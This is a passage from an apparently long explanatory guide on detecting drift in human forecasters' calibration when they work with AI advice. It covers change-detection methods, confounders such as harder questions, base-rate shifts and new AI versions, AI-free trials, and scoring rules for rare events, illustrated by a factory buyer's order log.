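Someone who has always been overconfident is miscalibrated but hasn't drifted. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) introduces PITMonitor, which raises an alarm only if the pattern of errors changes. It converts each outcome to a number between 0 and 1, as Arnold and colleagues do, and ranks it among all the earlier ones. If the pattern is stable, each new number is equally likely to take any rank, whether or not the forecasts are calibrated. If recent numbers cluster in certain ranks, an e-process, which is a running measure of the evidence against stability, grows. The method allows for a change at any date by spreading weight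 over all possible starting points.

Farran tested it on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 forecasts before the change and 2,500 after. It raised a false alarm before the change in 3.8% of streams and detected the change in the other 96.2%. The average delay was 77 forecasts for a sudden change, 189 for a gradual one and 1,919 for one that spread in stages to more kinds of cases. At the buyer's pace, those delays would be about four months, nine months and seven years. These times only illustrate the scale, because the simulated forecasts were of a continuous quantity, and each such outcome gives more information than a yes or no.

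ADWIN, a rival method, did better in the same simulations, with 0.9% false alarms and delays of 27, 27 and 115 forecasts, but it has no guarantee for monitoring that continues indefinitely.

PITMonitor has drawbacks for a person's log. It doesn't distinguish improvement from decline, so a successful training course could set it off. It assumes that the errors are independent and follow the same pattern until the change, which would not hold for seasonal suppliers. It also becomes less sensitive after a long stable period, and the signal of a change fades as new errors become part of the history, so a slow decline over several years may never set off an alarm.

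| Method | What an alarm means | Suited to yes-or-no events? | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM chart | The forecasts may have slipped by the chosen amount | Yes | A chosen slip, and tolerance for occasional false alarms |
| E-process with fixed factors | The forecasts were not calibrated throughout | Yes | A suspected direction of error |
| Henzi and colleagues | The forecasts were miscalibrated in some way | Yes | Preferably 2,000 or more cases |
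| Choe and Ramdas | One forecaster has scored better on average | Yes | A score with upper and lower limits, such as the Brier score |
| Arnold and colleagues | The forecast ranges were miscalibrated | Only with added random numbers | Forecasts of a full range of outcomes |
| PITMonitor | The pattern of errors changed | Only with added random numbers | A stable pattern before the change |

None of these alarms identifies the cause, which could be harder orders or a new version of the AI.

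### Overlapping and late-settling forecasts

The simplest e-process assumes that the buyer learns each outcome before she makes the next forecast. But her orders take about six weeks, so at five forecasts a week she has about 30 open at any time. If a strike delays all of them, she multiplies about 30 factors that all reflect the same event.

Henzi and Ziegel's method does not assume that overlapping outcomes are independent. It would split the buyer's log into 30 sequences, each containing every thirtieth forecast, multiply the factors within each sequence and average the 30 products. This is valid but extremely slow. Even if she were always wrong, with every order she called 80% arriving on time, each sequence would need nine forecasts for its product to reach 20, because 1.4⁹ is about 20.7. That is 270 forecasts in total, or more than a year. Detecting an eight-point slip would take around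 nine years at best. Choe and Ramdas describe finding a more powerful method for delayed outcomes as a challenging open problem.

If the orders are independent, she can multiply all the factors and keep the figure of about 160 forecasts. If some are related, a reasonable compromise is to use only one order from each related group, chosen at random before any of the group's outcomes are known. She would lose some evidence, but a strike could no longer trigger the alarm by itself.

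She should also enter results in order of deadline, not in the order she learns them. She knows an order is on time as soon as it arrives, but she knows one is late only when its deadline passes. If she updates the e-process as soon as she learns each result, the on-time orders are entered first, each multiplying the product by 1.4, and she may get a false alarm before the late ones are entered.

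### Pooling forecasts across people

A team can collect evidence much faster than one buyer. If ten buyers each make five 80% forecasts a week, and for all of them only 72% of those forecasts now come true, their combined log contains 170 such forecasts in less than four weeks. Pooling works well for detecting a change that affects everyone, such as a new AI whose confidence the whole team picks up.

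Pooling the team's forecasts is a very poor way to detect one person's drift. If one buyer slips to 72% and the other nine stay at 80%, the team's rate falls only to 79.2%. A single test on the pooled log would need about 15,600 forecasts to detect that drop, or six years of data at 50 forecasts a week. A test on her own log would detect it in eight months. If five buyers slip to 72% while the other five rise to 88%, the team's rate stays at 80%, and no amount of pooled data will reveal the problem.

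The pooled rate can also move when nobody's judgment has changed. If an overconfident buyer starts handling twice as many orders, the team will look more overconfident.

Testing each buyer separately makes a false alarm somewhere in the team more likely. With ten calibrated buyers and a 5% false alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. The average of several e-processes is valid even if the buyers' outcomes are related, so a manager can average the ten products and raise the alarm when the average reaches 20. This keeps the chance of a false alarm for the whole team at 5%. If nine products have fallen close to zero, the remaining one must reach 200, which takes about 290 forecasts from that buyer instead of 160.

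Multilevel models are another compromise. They estimate each person's calibration from her own log but pull the estimate towards the team's average, most strongly when her log is short. This keeps a manager from overreacting to a few unlucky orders, but it also makes a buyer who has just begun to drift look more like her colleagues than she is.

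## How can a change in the person be told from a change in the questions or the AI?

Suppose the factory buyer's control chart has raised an alarm because only 72% of the orders she gives an 80% chance of arriving late now do so. Her judgment may have worsened, or her orders may have become harder to predict. Suppliers in general may also have become more punctual, a new version of the AI may have led her to raise her final forecasts, or she may have started preventing delays to the orders that worry her most.

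| What may have changed | Typical sign in the log | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Her judgment | Her first forecasts get worse, but simple forecasts of the same orders don't | Compare her with a reference forecast that never changes |
| The difficulty of the orders | Her first forecasts, the AI's and a simple formula's all get worse | Compare similar orders, sorted by facts known beforehand |
| The base rate | All the points on the reliability diagram move up or down together | Compare her average forecast with the share that were late, then look at the slope |
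| The AI | The AI and final forecasts change on a particular date | Split the log at that date, and run both versions on the same orders |
| Decisions that alter outcomes | Orders she acted on are late less often than she forecast | Look separately at orders she left alone |
| Decisions that hide outcomes | Some probabilities have few settled cases | Count the missing cases, and compare only similar ones |

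### Harder questions

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argue that most of this effect is statistical, though many psychologists have treated it as a fact about how the mind works. They reviewed experiments in which people chose between two answers to a general-knowledge question and gave their confidence, from 50% to 100%.

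One cause is that luck affects both how hard a month looks and how overconfident the buyer looks, because both are calculated from the share of orders she gets right. Suppose she is perfectly calibrated and 75% confident on average. In an unlucky month she gets only 68% of her orders right, so the month looks hard and she looks 7 points overconfident. In a lucky month she gets 82% right, so the month looks easy and she looks 7 points underconfident.

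The ends of the confidence scale also contribute, because a random slip can only lower the reported confidence of someone who is certain and only raise that of someone who is guessing. Such slips therefore lower reported confidence on easy questions and raise it on hard ones.

The third cause is that confidence changes less than accuracy when questions get harder or easier. Suppose the buyer's confidence moves half as far from 75% as her accuracy does. When she is right 80% of the time, she is 77.5% confident, and when harder orders reduce her accuracy to 70%, she is 72.5% confident. She goes from 2.5 points underconfident to 2.5 points overconfident without any change in how she judges.

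In the question sets from Juslin and colleagues' own laboratory, overconfidence was about 6 points higher on a test where accuracy was 10 points lower. After they corrected for luck and the ends of the scale, the difference fell to 2 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, shows how hard it is to avoid the effect. If *d* is the share of right answers on a test and *f* is average confidence, overconfidence is *f* − *d*, and its covariance with accuracy across tests is

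cov(d, f − d) = cov(d, f) − var(d)

This is negative whenever accuracy varies more than confidence, which it nearly always does. The effect will appear both for a judge who gives exactly the right probability for every question and for one who picks numbers without reading the questions, so finding it in a log is not evidence about the person. To check for harder orders, the buyer should sort them by something she knew beforehand, such as the supplier's record, and never by how many she got right.

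The way questions are chosen for the log can also affect how overconfident people appear. Juslin and colleagues compared 95 sets of questions that researchers had picked with 35 sets drawn at random from a defined population, such as all the countries of the world. Average confidence was 73% in both, but accuracy was 64% on the picked questions and 72% on the random ones, so people were overconfident by 9 points and 1 point respectively. When they compared hard sets matched for accuracy, the gap was smaller, with overconfidence of 10 points on the picked questions and 5 on the random ones.

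An AI can change which questions reach a person, even if no one intends it. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the most accurate policy was to have the AI decide the cases where its confidence was high and have people decide the rest. If a factory adopted such a policy, its buyer would be left with the harder orders, and she could look overconfident within weeks even if her judgment hadn't changed.

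The AI's own forecasts can help tell these changes apart, because language models also show the hard-easy effect. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, which averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. On the hardest version of one task, guessing a person's age at death to within a year, the models' confidence averaged 34%, but their true chance of being right was about 10%. They were underconfident on easy tests. If the buyer's and the AI's curves flatten at the same time, harder orders are a likely explanation.

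### A changed base rate

Forecasters at the US Climate Prediction Center publish the chance that a coming month or three-month season will be cool, near normal or warm, and do the same for rainfall. Each category covered a third of the years from 1961 to 1990, so a forecaster with no useful information gives each a one-in-three chance. Wilks (2000), in *Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98*, checked four years of these outlooks for 102 areas of the country.

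Overall, the outlooks scored barely better than a constant forecast of one third. For seasons starting two weeks ahead, forecasters gave a warm season an average chance of 35%, but about 49% of seasons were warm. That bias alone adds 0.138² = 0.019 to the Brier score, more than the 0.012 the forecasts gained from resolution.

The forecasters could still tell warm seasons from cool ones. When their forecast probability of a warm season rose by 10 points, the share of seasons that were warm rose by about 18 points, so they should have moved their probabilities further from one third. Their score was low largely because the climate was warmer and wetter than the one they had used as their starting point.

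Regional differences support this explanation. In the north-central states, the average forecast probability of a warm season was 33% and about 31% of seasons were warm, so there was hardly any bias. In the north-west, the average forecast was 36% and about 60% of seasons were warm. The same forecasters stayed close to one third in both regions, but the climate had moved away from one third only in the north-west.

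A changed base rate couldn't explain everything. For forecasts of dry seasons made four to six months ahead, the slope was negative, meaning dry seasons were slightly rarer when forecasters thought them more likely. Shifting all of these forecasts to allow for a wetter climate would not have made them useful.

The warmer climate does not fully excuse the forecasters, because they might have noticed it. Wilks reports that the centre had since begun to take changing conditions into account. He also calculated a correction that moves the average forecast to the observed rate and widens the differences between forecasts. It would raise a 45% chance of warmth two weeks ahead to about 70%. He fitted the correction to the same four years, so it would do less well on new ones. The effective sample was also much smaller than the number of forecasts, because neighbouring areas and overlapping seasons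 tend to have similar outcomes.

A change in the base rate would look different from overconfidence in the buyer's log. Suppose the share of late orders rises from 50% to 60%, and her evidence about each order is as informative as before. If she doesn't adjust, the orders she gives a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of being late will be late about 39%, 60% and 78% of the time. All three points lie above the diagonal, whereas overconfidence would flatten the line. Not adjusting is still a mistake, but she can fix it by looking up last quarter's late rate.

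### A new AI version

Replacing one AI with another can greatly change how well calibrated the advice is. On the age-at-death task, the five reasoning models that Michael and colleagues tested averaged 54% confidence and scored 54%. The six ordinary chat models scored 53% but averaged 67% confidence. A buyer whose supplier switched from a reasoning model to a chat model could suddenly become overconfident in her final forecasts.

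If the supplier announces a change to the AI, the version field in the log shows when it happened. Otherwise, the buyer's software can send the same few old prompts every week and check for a sudden change in the answers. When a new version arrives, running it and the old one on the same orders for a month shows how far their forecasts differ. The buyer's first forecasts should not change right away, but they may shift later if she picks up the new version's level of confidence.

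### Decisions that change or hide the outcome

Suppose the buyer gives each of 100 orders an 80% chance of being late, and 80 would be late if she did nothing. She pays for faster shipping on 40 of them, which prevents half the delays in that group. Of the 60 orders she leaves alone, 48 are late, and of the 40 she speeds up, 16 are late. Only 64 orders are late in total, so she seems overconfident by 16 percentage points because acting on her forecasts prevented 16 delays.

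*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves, for a simple setting with two groups of patients, that a model which is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has changed nothing, and so was useless for their decisions. A model can lose calibration because its forecasts helped.

They also show how a model's accurate predictions can hide the harm its use does to patients. In their hypothetical example, a hospital uses predicted survival to decide who gets radiotherapy. It stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours because they have the worst outlook, even though those tumours respond best to the treatment. The untreated patients die sooner, as the model predicted, so the model separates long from short survival even better than before.

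One remedy is to check only the cases in which nobody intervened. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that this is valid if the decision to act depends only on the forecast and other facts in the record. Suppose the buyer also phones each supplier and pays for faster shipping when the answer sounds evasive. The orders she leaves alone are less likely to be late than she forecast, and perhaps only 70% of those she gave an 80% chance of being late arrive late. Feng and colleagues show that she can still detect a change by comparing later results with that 70%, as long as she keeps deciding when to intervene in the same way. If she starts to rely more on the phone calls, the figure will change even if her forecasts are as good as before.

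Too much trust in the AI weakens this check. If the buyer acts on every order that the AI gives a high chance of being late, no untouched orders remain to show whether those forecasts are still right. Feng and colleagues simulated how such over-trust can delay the discovery that a model has deteriorated.

Other decisions prevent anyone from observing the outcome. A credit officer never learns whether the applicants she refused would have defaulted. If she refuses everyone she gives more than a 15% chance of default, her log can't be used to check forecasts above 15%. If she also refuses some applicants at 10% because of a bad interview, the remaining applicants at 10% will default less often than she forecast. Refusals belong in the log so that a change in her lending policy isn't mistaken for a change in her calibration.

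### Comparing each forecast with a frozen one

Even after these checks, people can disagree about whether the person, the questions or the AI changed. Three study designs can resolve more of that disagreement. The easiest uses reference forecasts from a formula that nobody updates. Before monitoring starts, an analyst writes a simple formula for the chance of a late delivery, perhaps based on the supplier's past record and the size of the order. Software applies it to every new order and never shows the buyer the result.

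Tracking the gap between her Brier score and the formula's helps distinguish a change in her forecasting from a change in the questions. If the score for her first forecasts rises from 0.200 to 0.220 while the formula's rises from 0.215 to 0.235, the orders have probably become harder to forecast. If the formula's score stays at 0.215, her forecasting has probably become worse.

The design takes little work after the initial setup, but a frozen formula becomes less accurate over time. The 1961–90 climate was a frozen reference of this kind, and by 1995 it described much of the country poorly. A buyer whose skill is constant will seem to improve against the formula as it goes out of date. It helps to have an analyst refit a second formula every year and to treat disagreement between the two with suspicion. A locked copy of the AI would be a stronger reference, if the supplier will keep one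 running.

### Testing whether the person adds anything to the AI

The second design uses the first forecast and the AI forecast together to predict what happened. If *q* is the chance that an order is late, the analyst fits

log(q / (1 − q)) = a + b × log(first / (1 − first)) + c × log(AI / (1 − AI))

When *b* is zero, the buyer's forecast adds no information beyond the AI's. Fitting the equation separately for each year shows whether her contribution is shrinking.

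This requires no new data, but the estimate is imprecise because the two forecasts are usually similar. With 200 orders and moderate disagreement, the standard error of *b* would be around 0.25, so a fall from 0.4 to 0.1 from one year to the next couldn't be distinguished from chance. The coefficient can also fall because the AI has learned what the buyer knows, even if her skill hasn't declined.

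A table that pairs each possible machine forecast with each possible human forecast gives more detail. Sangster and Manker (1986), in *Some Proposals for Modifying the Probability of Precipitation Program*, kept the table to 36 cells by allowing only six probabilities. Sangster forecast rain for 30 stations in the central United States on 62 days. When the machine guidance was 30% and he said 50%, it rained on 20 of 38 occasions, so he was right to raise the forecast. When the guidance was 90% and he said 70%, it rained 89% of the time, so he should not have lowered it. He worked from a newer weather model than the guidance did, which may account for some of his success.

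*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) offers a test that doesn't assume any equation. It pairs cases the algorithm can't distinguish and swaps the human predictions within each pair. Suppose the AI gives two orders a 60% chance of being late, and the buyer gives one 75% and the other 45%. If her knowledge adds nothing to the AI's forecast, swapping her two numbers is as likely to improve her score as to worsen it. A computer makes random swaps across all the pairs, perhaps a thousand times, and counts how often the shuffled forecasts score as well as the real ones.

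They applied it to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the gut. Doctors admitted 86% of them, and 55% of their decisions to admit or discharge were correct. A standard risk score with a low cut-off was right 60% of the time and caught 98% of the patients who needed care, compared with 99% for the doctors. With the cut-off that maximised accuracy, the score was right 79% of the time but missed about a quarter of the patients who needed care.

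The doctors still had information that the score didn't include. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine of the score's inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions made the result worse in 42 pairs and better in only 2. For example, a doctor can learn from talking to a patient that he takes blood thinners, which isn't one of the score's inputs. Doctors might have less to add to the advice of an AI with access to that information.

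The test can show that a person adds something, but not how much. It also doesn't account for decisions that change the outcome, so the buyer would have to handle rescued orders separately. She also needs enough orders with the same or nearly the same AI forecast.

### Withholding the AI on random cases

In an AI-free trial, the buyer judges a randomly chosen order without the AI's answer and acts on her own forecast. Software tells her beforehand that no answer is coming, so she has a reason to forecast carefully. The scores of these forecasts estimate her unaided skill. Comparing them with the scores of her final forecasts on other orders estimates what the AI contributes. Comparing them with the scores of her first forecasts on those orders shows whether she enters first forecasts carelessly because she expects the AI's answer.

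If the AI improves her Brier score by 0.03 and the software withholds its advice on one order in ten, her average gets worse by 0.003. The bigger drawback is the time needed. Detecting a decline of 0.03 in unaided skill takes roughly 550 AI-free orders before the decline and as many after it. At 26 a year, one buyer would need about 21 years to collect each set. A company with 50 buyers would collect 550 in about five months, but the result would describe the group, not any one buyer. Subtracting the frozen formula's score on the same orders removes some of the noise.

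It may be possible to run the trials while losing less accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues found that when the AI decided the cases where its confidence was high, hiding its probabilities on the remaining cases made no detectable difference to accuracy. An employer could therefore withhold the AI only where its confidence is low, but would learn nothing about people's skill on the high-confidence cases.

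In medicine, withholding advice can harm someone who never agreed to the experiment. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, discuss a similar practice, in which doctors don't receive risk scores for randomly chosen patients, to gather data for updating the model. They think a case can be made for doing this with a Scottish score that predicts emergency admission within a year, because the danger isn't immediate and doctors have plenty of other information. They call it a gross violation of research ethics, even with consent, for a model that checks hospital patients for sepsis every 15 minutes.

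One argument for hold-outs is that patients as a group benefit from a more accurate model. An AI-free trial that tests doctors would need a different justification for its risk, such as showing that the hospital is unready for a software failure. Ordinary trials also rely on real doubt about which treatment is better, and that doubt disappears once an AI is known to help. Asking for volunteers doesn't solve the problem, since they may differ from other patients. Randomizing whole hospitals gives everyone at a hospital the same care, but makes care depend on where people live.

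Cost, time or a lack of real doubt about the result can rule out a randomised trial, as *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) notes for medical alerts. A hospital can instead have doctors judge old cases with known outcomes, or record each doctor's first forecast and then show the AI's answer before anyone acts. These methods test unaided work less well than a trial would, but they don't put patients at risk.

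### Two years of better scores and worse judgment

The figures below are invented, for a team of buyers large enough that chance has little effect. They are Brier scores except in the last column, which shows the average of (first forecast − AI forecast) × (outcome − AI forecast), the measure introduced earlier for what people know that the AI's forecasts leave out.

| Half-year | Frozen formula | First forecast | AI-free trials | AI forecast | Final forecast | What the buyers add |
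|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.215 | 0.200 | 0.199 | 0.190 | 0.188 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.214 | 0.208 | 0.207 | 0.178 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.216 | 0.218 | 0.217 | 0.165 | 0.167 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.215 | 0.230 | 0.228 | 0.150 | 0.151 | −0.001 |

The score for the buyers' final forecasts improved steadily over two years, from 0.188 to 0.151, because the AI's own score improved from 0.190 to 0.150 and the buyers went from moving halfway towards its forecasts to moving nine tenths of the way. A manager who reads only the final forecasts, and not the AI column, sees the improvement but not its cause. The version field would show when each improvement in the AI arrived.

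Meanwhile, the first forecasts got worse, from 0.200 to 0.230. The formula's score barely changed, so the orders were no harder to forecast. The AI-free trials worsened almost as much as the first forecasts, so carelessness was not the main reason. The decision field should also show that the buyers rescued about the same share of orders throughout. By the end, the buyers' own forecasts were worse than those of a formula that uses only the supplier's record and the order's size.

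The last column also fell, but it would have fallen somewhat even if the buyers had kept their skill, because a better AI leaves them less to add. The first forecasts and the AI-free trials are better evidence that their skill declined.

### Does unaided skill still matter?

A manager could reasonably ask why losing unaided skill matters if the AI is always available. In the example, the loss barely affected the final forecasts. If the first forecasts had stayed at 0.200 and still contained a little information that the AI's lacked, the final score in the last half-year would have been about 0.150 instead of 0.151. Software failures are also a weak reason to practise forecasting without the AI. If the AI is unavailable for one order in 200, a decline of 0.03 in unaided skill worsens the average score by 0.00015.

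The manager could also cite Agarwal and colleagues' estimate that people would add almost nothing to a 2026 model, even though the best policy would still have them check a substantial share of the statements.

The usual reply is that people must still notice when the AI is wrong. Suppose that on one order in 50 the AI gives a 10% chance of lateness when the true chance is 90%. Anyone who copies it has an expected Brier score of 0.73 on that order, compared with 0.09 for the right forecast. A buyer who notices and corrects half of these errors improves her average score by about 0.006, which is about forty times as much as the software failures worsen it. A few badly misjudged orders may also matter more to the factory than the average does.

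But she has to recognise the errors without overruling too many good forecasts. If she replaces 7% of the AI's good forecasts with her own and makes each 0.1 worse, she loses more than she gained. So telling people to stay alert isn't enough. Undergraduates in the experiments by Jones and colleagues often followed an AI that was always wrong, and the Polish endoscopy study suggests that professionals' unaided performance can decline once they have an AI.

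Software can also watch for AI errors by scoring the AI's forecasts as orders settle. That would catch a persistent fault, but only after six weeks of bad forecasts, and in lending it could take two years. A person can object before the money is spent. In the radiotherapy example, scoring would not reveal the mistake at all because the model's record never gets worse, and only someone who knows how fast-growing tumours respond to treatment would see it.

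The value of unaided skill therefore depends on how often the AI makes large errors, how soon outcomes expose them, and whether people catch them. An analyst can check the last of these directly from the log by splitting the orders on which the AI was confident according to whether the buyer's first forecast strongly disagreed, then comparing how often the AI was wrong in each group. If it was wrong no more often when the buyer disagreed, she isn't noticing its errors, and keeping her as a safeguard gives the factory little protection.

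## What can be scored when the event is rare?

Late orders are common enough that a few months of forecasts can reveal a serious error. The worst outcome for the factory, a missing part that stops the production line, is much rarer. Suppose the buyer places five orders a week and correctly gives each a 1% chance of stopping the line. She will see two or three stoppages a year on average.

If the true chance rises to 2% and she keeps saying 1%, the formula used earlier for late orders shows that about 800 forecasts are needed for an 80% chance of detecting the error with a one-sided 5% test. That formula uses a bell curve to approximate the number of events, which Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) note in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* is unreliable for probabilities near zero. An exact calculation gives about 900.

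| True frequency when she says 1% | Forecasts needed | Time at five a week |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | about 900 | 3½ years |
| 3% | about 260 | 1 year |
| 5% | about 110 | 5 months |

For an event ten times rarer, these times are about ten times longer. Excessive caution also takes longer to detect. If she says 1% when the true chance is 0.5%, she needs about 2,000 forecasts, or nearly eight years, to detect the error.

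A record with no stoppages is weak evidence that a buyer's low forecasts were calibrated. If she makes 300 forecasts and the line never stops, the 95% upper limit on the true chance of a stoppage is still about 1% per order, because a 1% risk would produce no stoppages in 300 orders about 5% of the time. If she had forecast 0.1% every time, she could have understated the risk almost tenfold.

The error also hardly shows in her scores. Saying 1% when the truth is 2% adds an average of 0.0001 to her Brier score per forecast, and a single stoppage adds as much to her total as that mistake does over 9,800 forecasts. The increase in her logarithmic score is larger, about 0.004, but it gives her no extra evidence. Serafini and colleagues show that when two forecasters each repeat a fixed probability, the difference between their scores depends only on how many events happened.

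In one example, one forecaster gives each of 10,000 small regions a 0.1% chance of an earthquake, and a second gives each a 0.033% chance. The scores clearly favour the first forecaster only if more than 12 regions have an earthquake, and the second only if fewer than two do. If 0.1% is exactly right, the expected number is ten, and the scores will clearly favour the first forecaster only about one time in five.

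The Brier score can also rank people in an unhelpful order. *The problem with the Brier score* points out that when the true chance is 10%, a forecast of 0% scores better on average than one of 25%. In general, someone who ignores a small risk completely will score better on average than anyone whose forecast is more than double the true chance. A log of rare events therefore needs the logarithmic score as well, with a lower floor on forecasts than the 0.5% suggested earlier.

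### The airport forecasts of 1976

The weather offices in the western United States that competed with the machine guidance also forecast low cloud at airports. From March to December 1976, seven offices predicted the ceiling, roughly the height of the cloud base, at 16 airports. They used five categories. The lowest three covered ceilings below 1,000 feet, which occurred in 1,382 of 27,884 cases (5%).

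Snellman reported that the forecasters got 28% of these low ceilings right and the machine 11%. Yet the Weather Service's official scores were close, at 67.3 for the forecasters and 66.6 for the machine. MacDonald published the counts, which show why the scores were so close and how many false alarms the forecasters gave.

| | Forecasters | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Low ceilings forecast in exactly the right category | 391 (28%) | 150 (11%) |
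| Low ceilings forecast in any low category | 698 (51%) | 262 (19%) |
| False alarms, as a share of low-ceiling forecasts | 529 of 1,227 (43%) | 226 of 488 (46%) |
| Correct forecasts in all five categories | 24,977 | 24,978 |

Breaking the forecasts down by ceiling height explains the last row. The forecasters were right 241 more times than the machine when the ceiling was below 1,000 feet, and 223 more times when it was between 1,000 and 1,900 feet. But they were right 465 fewer times when it was higher, so they had one fewer correct forecast overall. Someone who forecast a high ceiling every time would have beaten both, with 90.4% correct. The official score, which MacDonald called "a poor standard of comparison", was more complex than a percentage, but it also averaged over all the cases, nine tenths of which had high ceilings.

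The forecasters caught 436 more low ceilings than the machine and gave 303 more false alarms. This made them more useful unless a false alarm was over 1.4 times as harmful as a miss, which seems unlikely if a false alarm means carrying extra fuel and a miss means being unable to land. A slightly smaller share of their warnings were false, so they didn't catch more low ceilings by warning indiscriminately.

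They led partly because the machine had a known fault: it forecast low ceilings only about a third as often as they occurred. A version adjusted to warn more often would have caught more low ceilings, probably with a higher share of false alarms. Because both gave categories instead of probabilities, we can't tell from these figures whether either was calibrated.

### Judging people only by disasters

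Scoring people only on the disasters that occur rewards those who always predict disaster, as Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show in *Forecaster's Dilemma*.

In one simulation, outcomes varied around zero, and one forecaster knew everything that anyone could know about each outcome beforehand. Another, called the extremist, added 2.5 to each of the first forecaster's predictions. Over 10,000 cases, the extremist's average squared error was 6.96, compared with 0.67 for the first forecaster. But on only the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's average squared error was lower, at 1.61 compared with 2.12.

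The same thing happened with real forecasts. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models of US inflation between 1985 and 2011. When they scored only the roughly 10% of quarters with the highest inflation, all four models appeared to predict inflation better a year ahead than in the current quarter. This absurd result disappeared when they scored every quarter.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will seem to have underestimated the danger if critics look only at the disasters. People often judge forecasters this way after a catastrophe. An earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, and a court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted them in 2015.

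If the buyer's manager reviewed only the orders that stopped the line, she would do best to give every order a very high chance of stopping it. Counting every order but giving the stoppages extra weight has a similar effect. If a stoppage counts *w* times as much as any other outcome and she believes its chance is *p*, her best report under the Brier score is

wp / (wp + 1 − p)

With a belief of 1% and a weight of 99, she should say 50%.

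The manager can safely select cases by their forecasts instead. She could review every order she gave at least a 5% chance of stopping the line, whether or not it did. This would miss the dangerous orders she rated at 1%, so it can't replace a score for the whole log.

### Weighting regions instead of outcomes

The proper way to emphasise extremes is to decide beforehand which part of the range matters and score everyone's forecasts for that part in every case. Suppose the buyer forecasts how many days late an order will be, and the line stops after ten. The score that Lerch and colleagues recommend, the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score, is

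weighted score = ∫ w(z) × (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here *y* is the actual delay, F(z) is the probability she gave to a delay of at most *z* days, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the delay was at most *z* days and 0 otherwise. Each squared term is the Brier score for one cut-off, and *w(z)* is the weight given to that cut-off. If *w* is 0 below ten days and 1 from ten days up, the score depends only on her probabilities for cut-offs of ten days or more.

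Orders that arrive on time still count toward the score. Someone who gives every order a 90% chance of being more than ten days late gets a penalty of 0.81 at that cut-off for each order that isn't. When Lerch and colleagues applied the weighted score to their simulation, the best forecaster scored 0.018 and the extremist scored 0.575.

Australian meteorologists used a similar score to test whether they were improving on automated forecasts. By 2019, an automated system produced most of their public temperature forecasts, but they still adjusted them in extreme heat because they believed this helped. *The Jive Verification System and its Transformative Impact on Weather Forecasting Operations* (Loveday, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) compares the meteorologists' forecasts with the automated ones for the very hot summer of 2019–20. Average squared error did not reveal the difference between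 them. A score weighted towards temperatures above each weather station's 97th percentile showed that the meteorologists' forecasts were clearly better one to three days ahead. At the shorter ranges, the adjustments gained about a day of lead time, so a forecast made two days ahead was roughly as good as an automated one made the day before.

That score was for forecasts of a single number and used a method from *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021). *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) uses the version for probability forecasts to compare how well an AI weather model and a conventional one predict heavy rain.

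Region weighting removes the incentive to exaggerate, but it doesn't help with a yes-or-no forecast. "Will this order stop the line?" has only one cut-off, so the weight multiplies every score by the same number and doesn't change how forecasts rank. For the weighting to help, the buyer has to forecast an amount, such as the number of days late.

Weighting also doesn't make up for a lack of events. In the simulation, a forecaster who knew only the long-run range of outcomes had a weighted score of 0.019, almost the same as the best forecaster's 0.018. The gap was much wider on the unweighted score, 0.57 to 0.46. If no outcome reaches the weighted region, the best score goes to whoever gave that region the lowest probability. After a year without long delays, a buyer who said they were impossible would beat one who correctly gave each a 1% chance. In another simulation with 100 outcomes, moving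 the cut-off further out made tests less likely to pick the better forecast and more likely to pick the worse one. Lerch and colleagues conclude that weighted scores are usually little better than ordinary ones at detecting differences between forecasts.

The Australian comparison avoided this problem because it covered weather stations across a continent during an exceptionally hot summer. One buyer's log won't contain as many extremes, so she needs to score something that happens more often.

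### Pooling

The simplest way to get more events is to combine logs. The airport study had 1,382 low ceilings because it covered 16 airports, an average of about 86 each. These counts overstate the evidence, since one spell of fog could be counted several times. Ten buyers who each make five 1% forecasts a week would collect 900 forecasts in 18 weeks, enough to detect that the risk had doubled to 2%, if all of them had missed the change.

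But as with late orders, pooling reveals only mistakes that the buyers share, not a change in one of them.

The buyer could instead pool different rare events from her own work, such as stoppages, counterfeit parts and supplier bankruptcies. She would add up her stated probabilities and compare the total with the number of events that occurred. If she makes 260 forecasts of 1% in a year, the total is 2.6 expected events, and six actual events would be just enough evidence, at the 5% level, that her forecasts were too low. Forecasts with different probabilities, such as 0.5% and 3%, can go into the same total.

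But this assumes that her errors are all in the same direction. If she understates the risk of bankruptcy and overstates the risk of counterfeits, the two errors can cancel out. And a recession that bankrupts several suppliers is only one piece of evidence, like the port strike.

### Precursors and near misses

A precursor is a more common event that usually comes before the rare one. Suppose 10% of orders are more than five days late, and one in ten of those stops the line. If long delays become twice as common without the buyer noticing, scoring about 70 forecasts of such delays will probably reveal the change. That takes 14 weeks, compared with more than three years for forecasts of line stoppages.

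Precursors speed up the test of the first step, but not of the second, from a long delay to a stoppage. If the factory cuts its spare stock so that one long delay in five stops the line, the risk of a stoppage doubles while her forecasts of delays remain perfectly calibrated. She could also forecast the chance that the line will stop if the order is more than five days late. But only about 26 orders a year will be that late, so collecting 70 would take almost three years.

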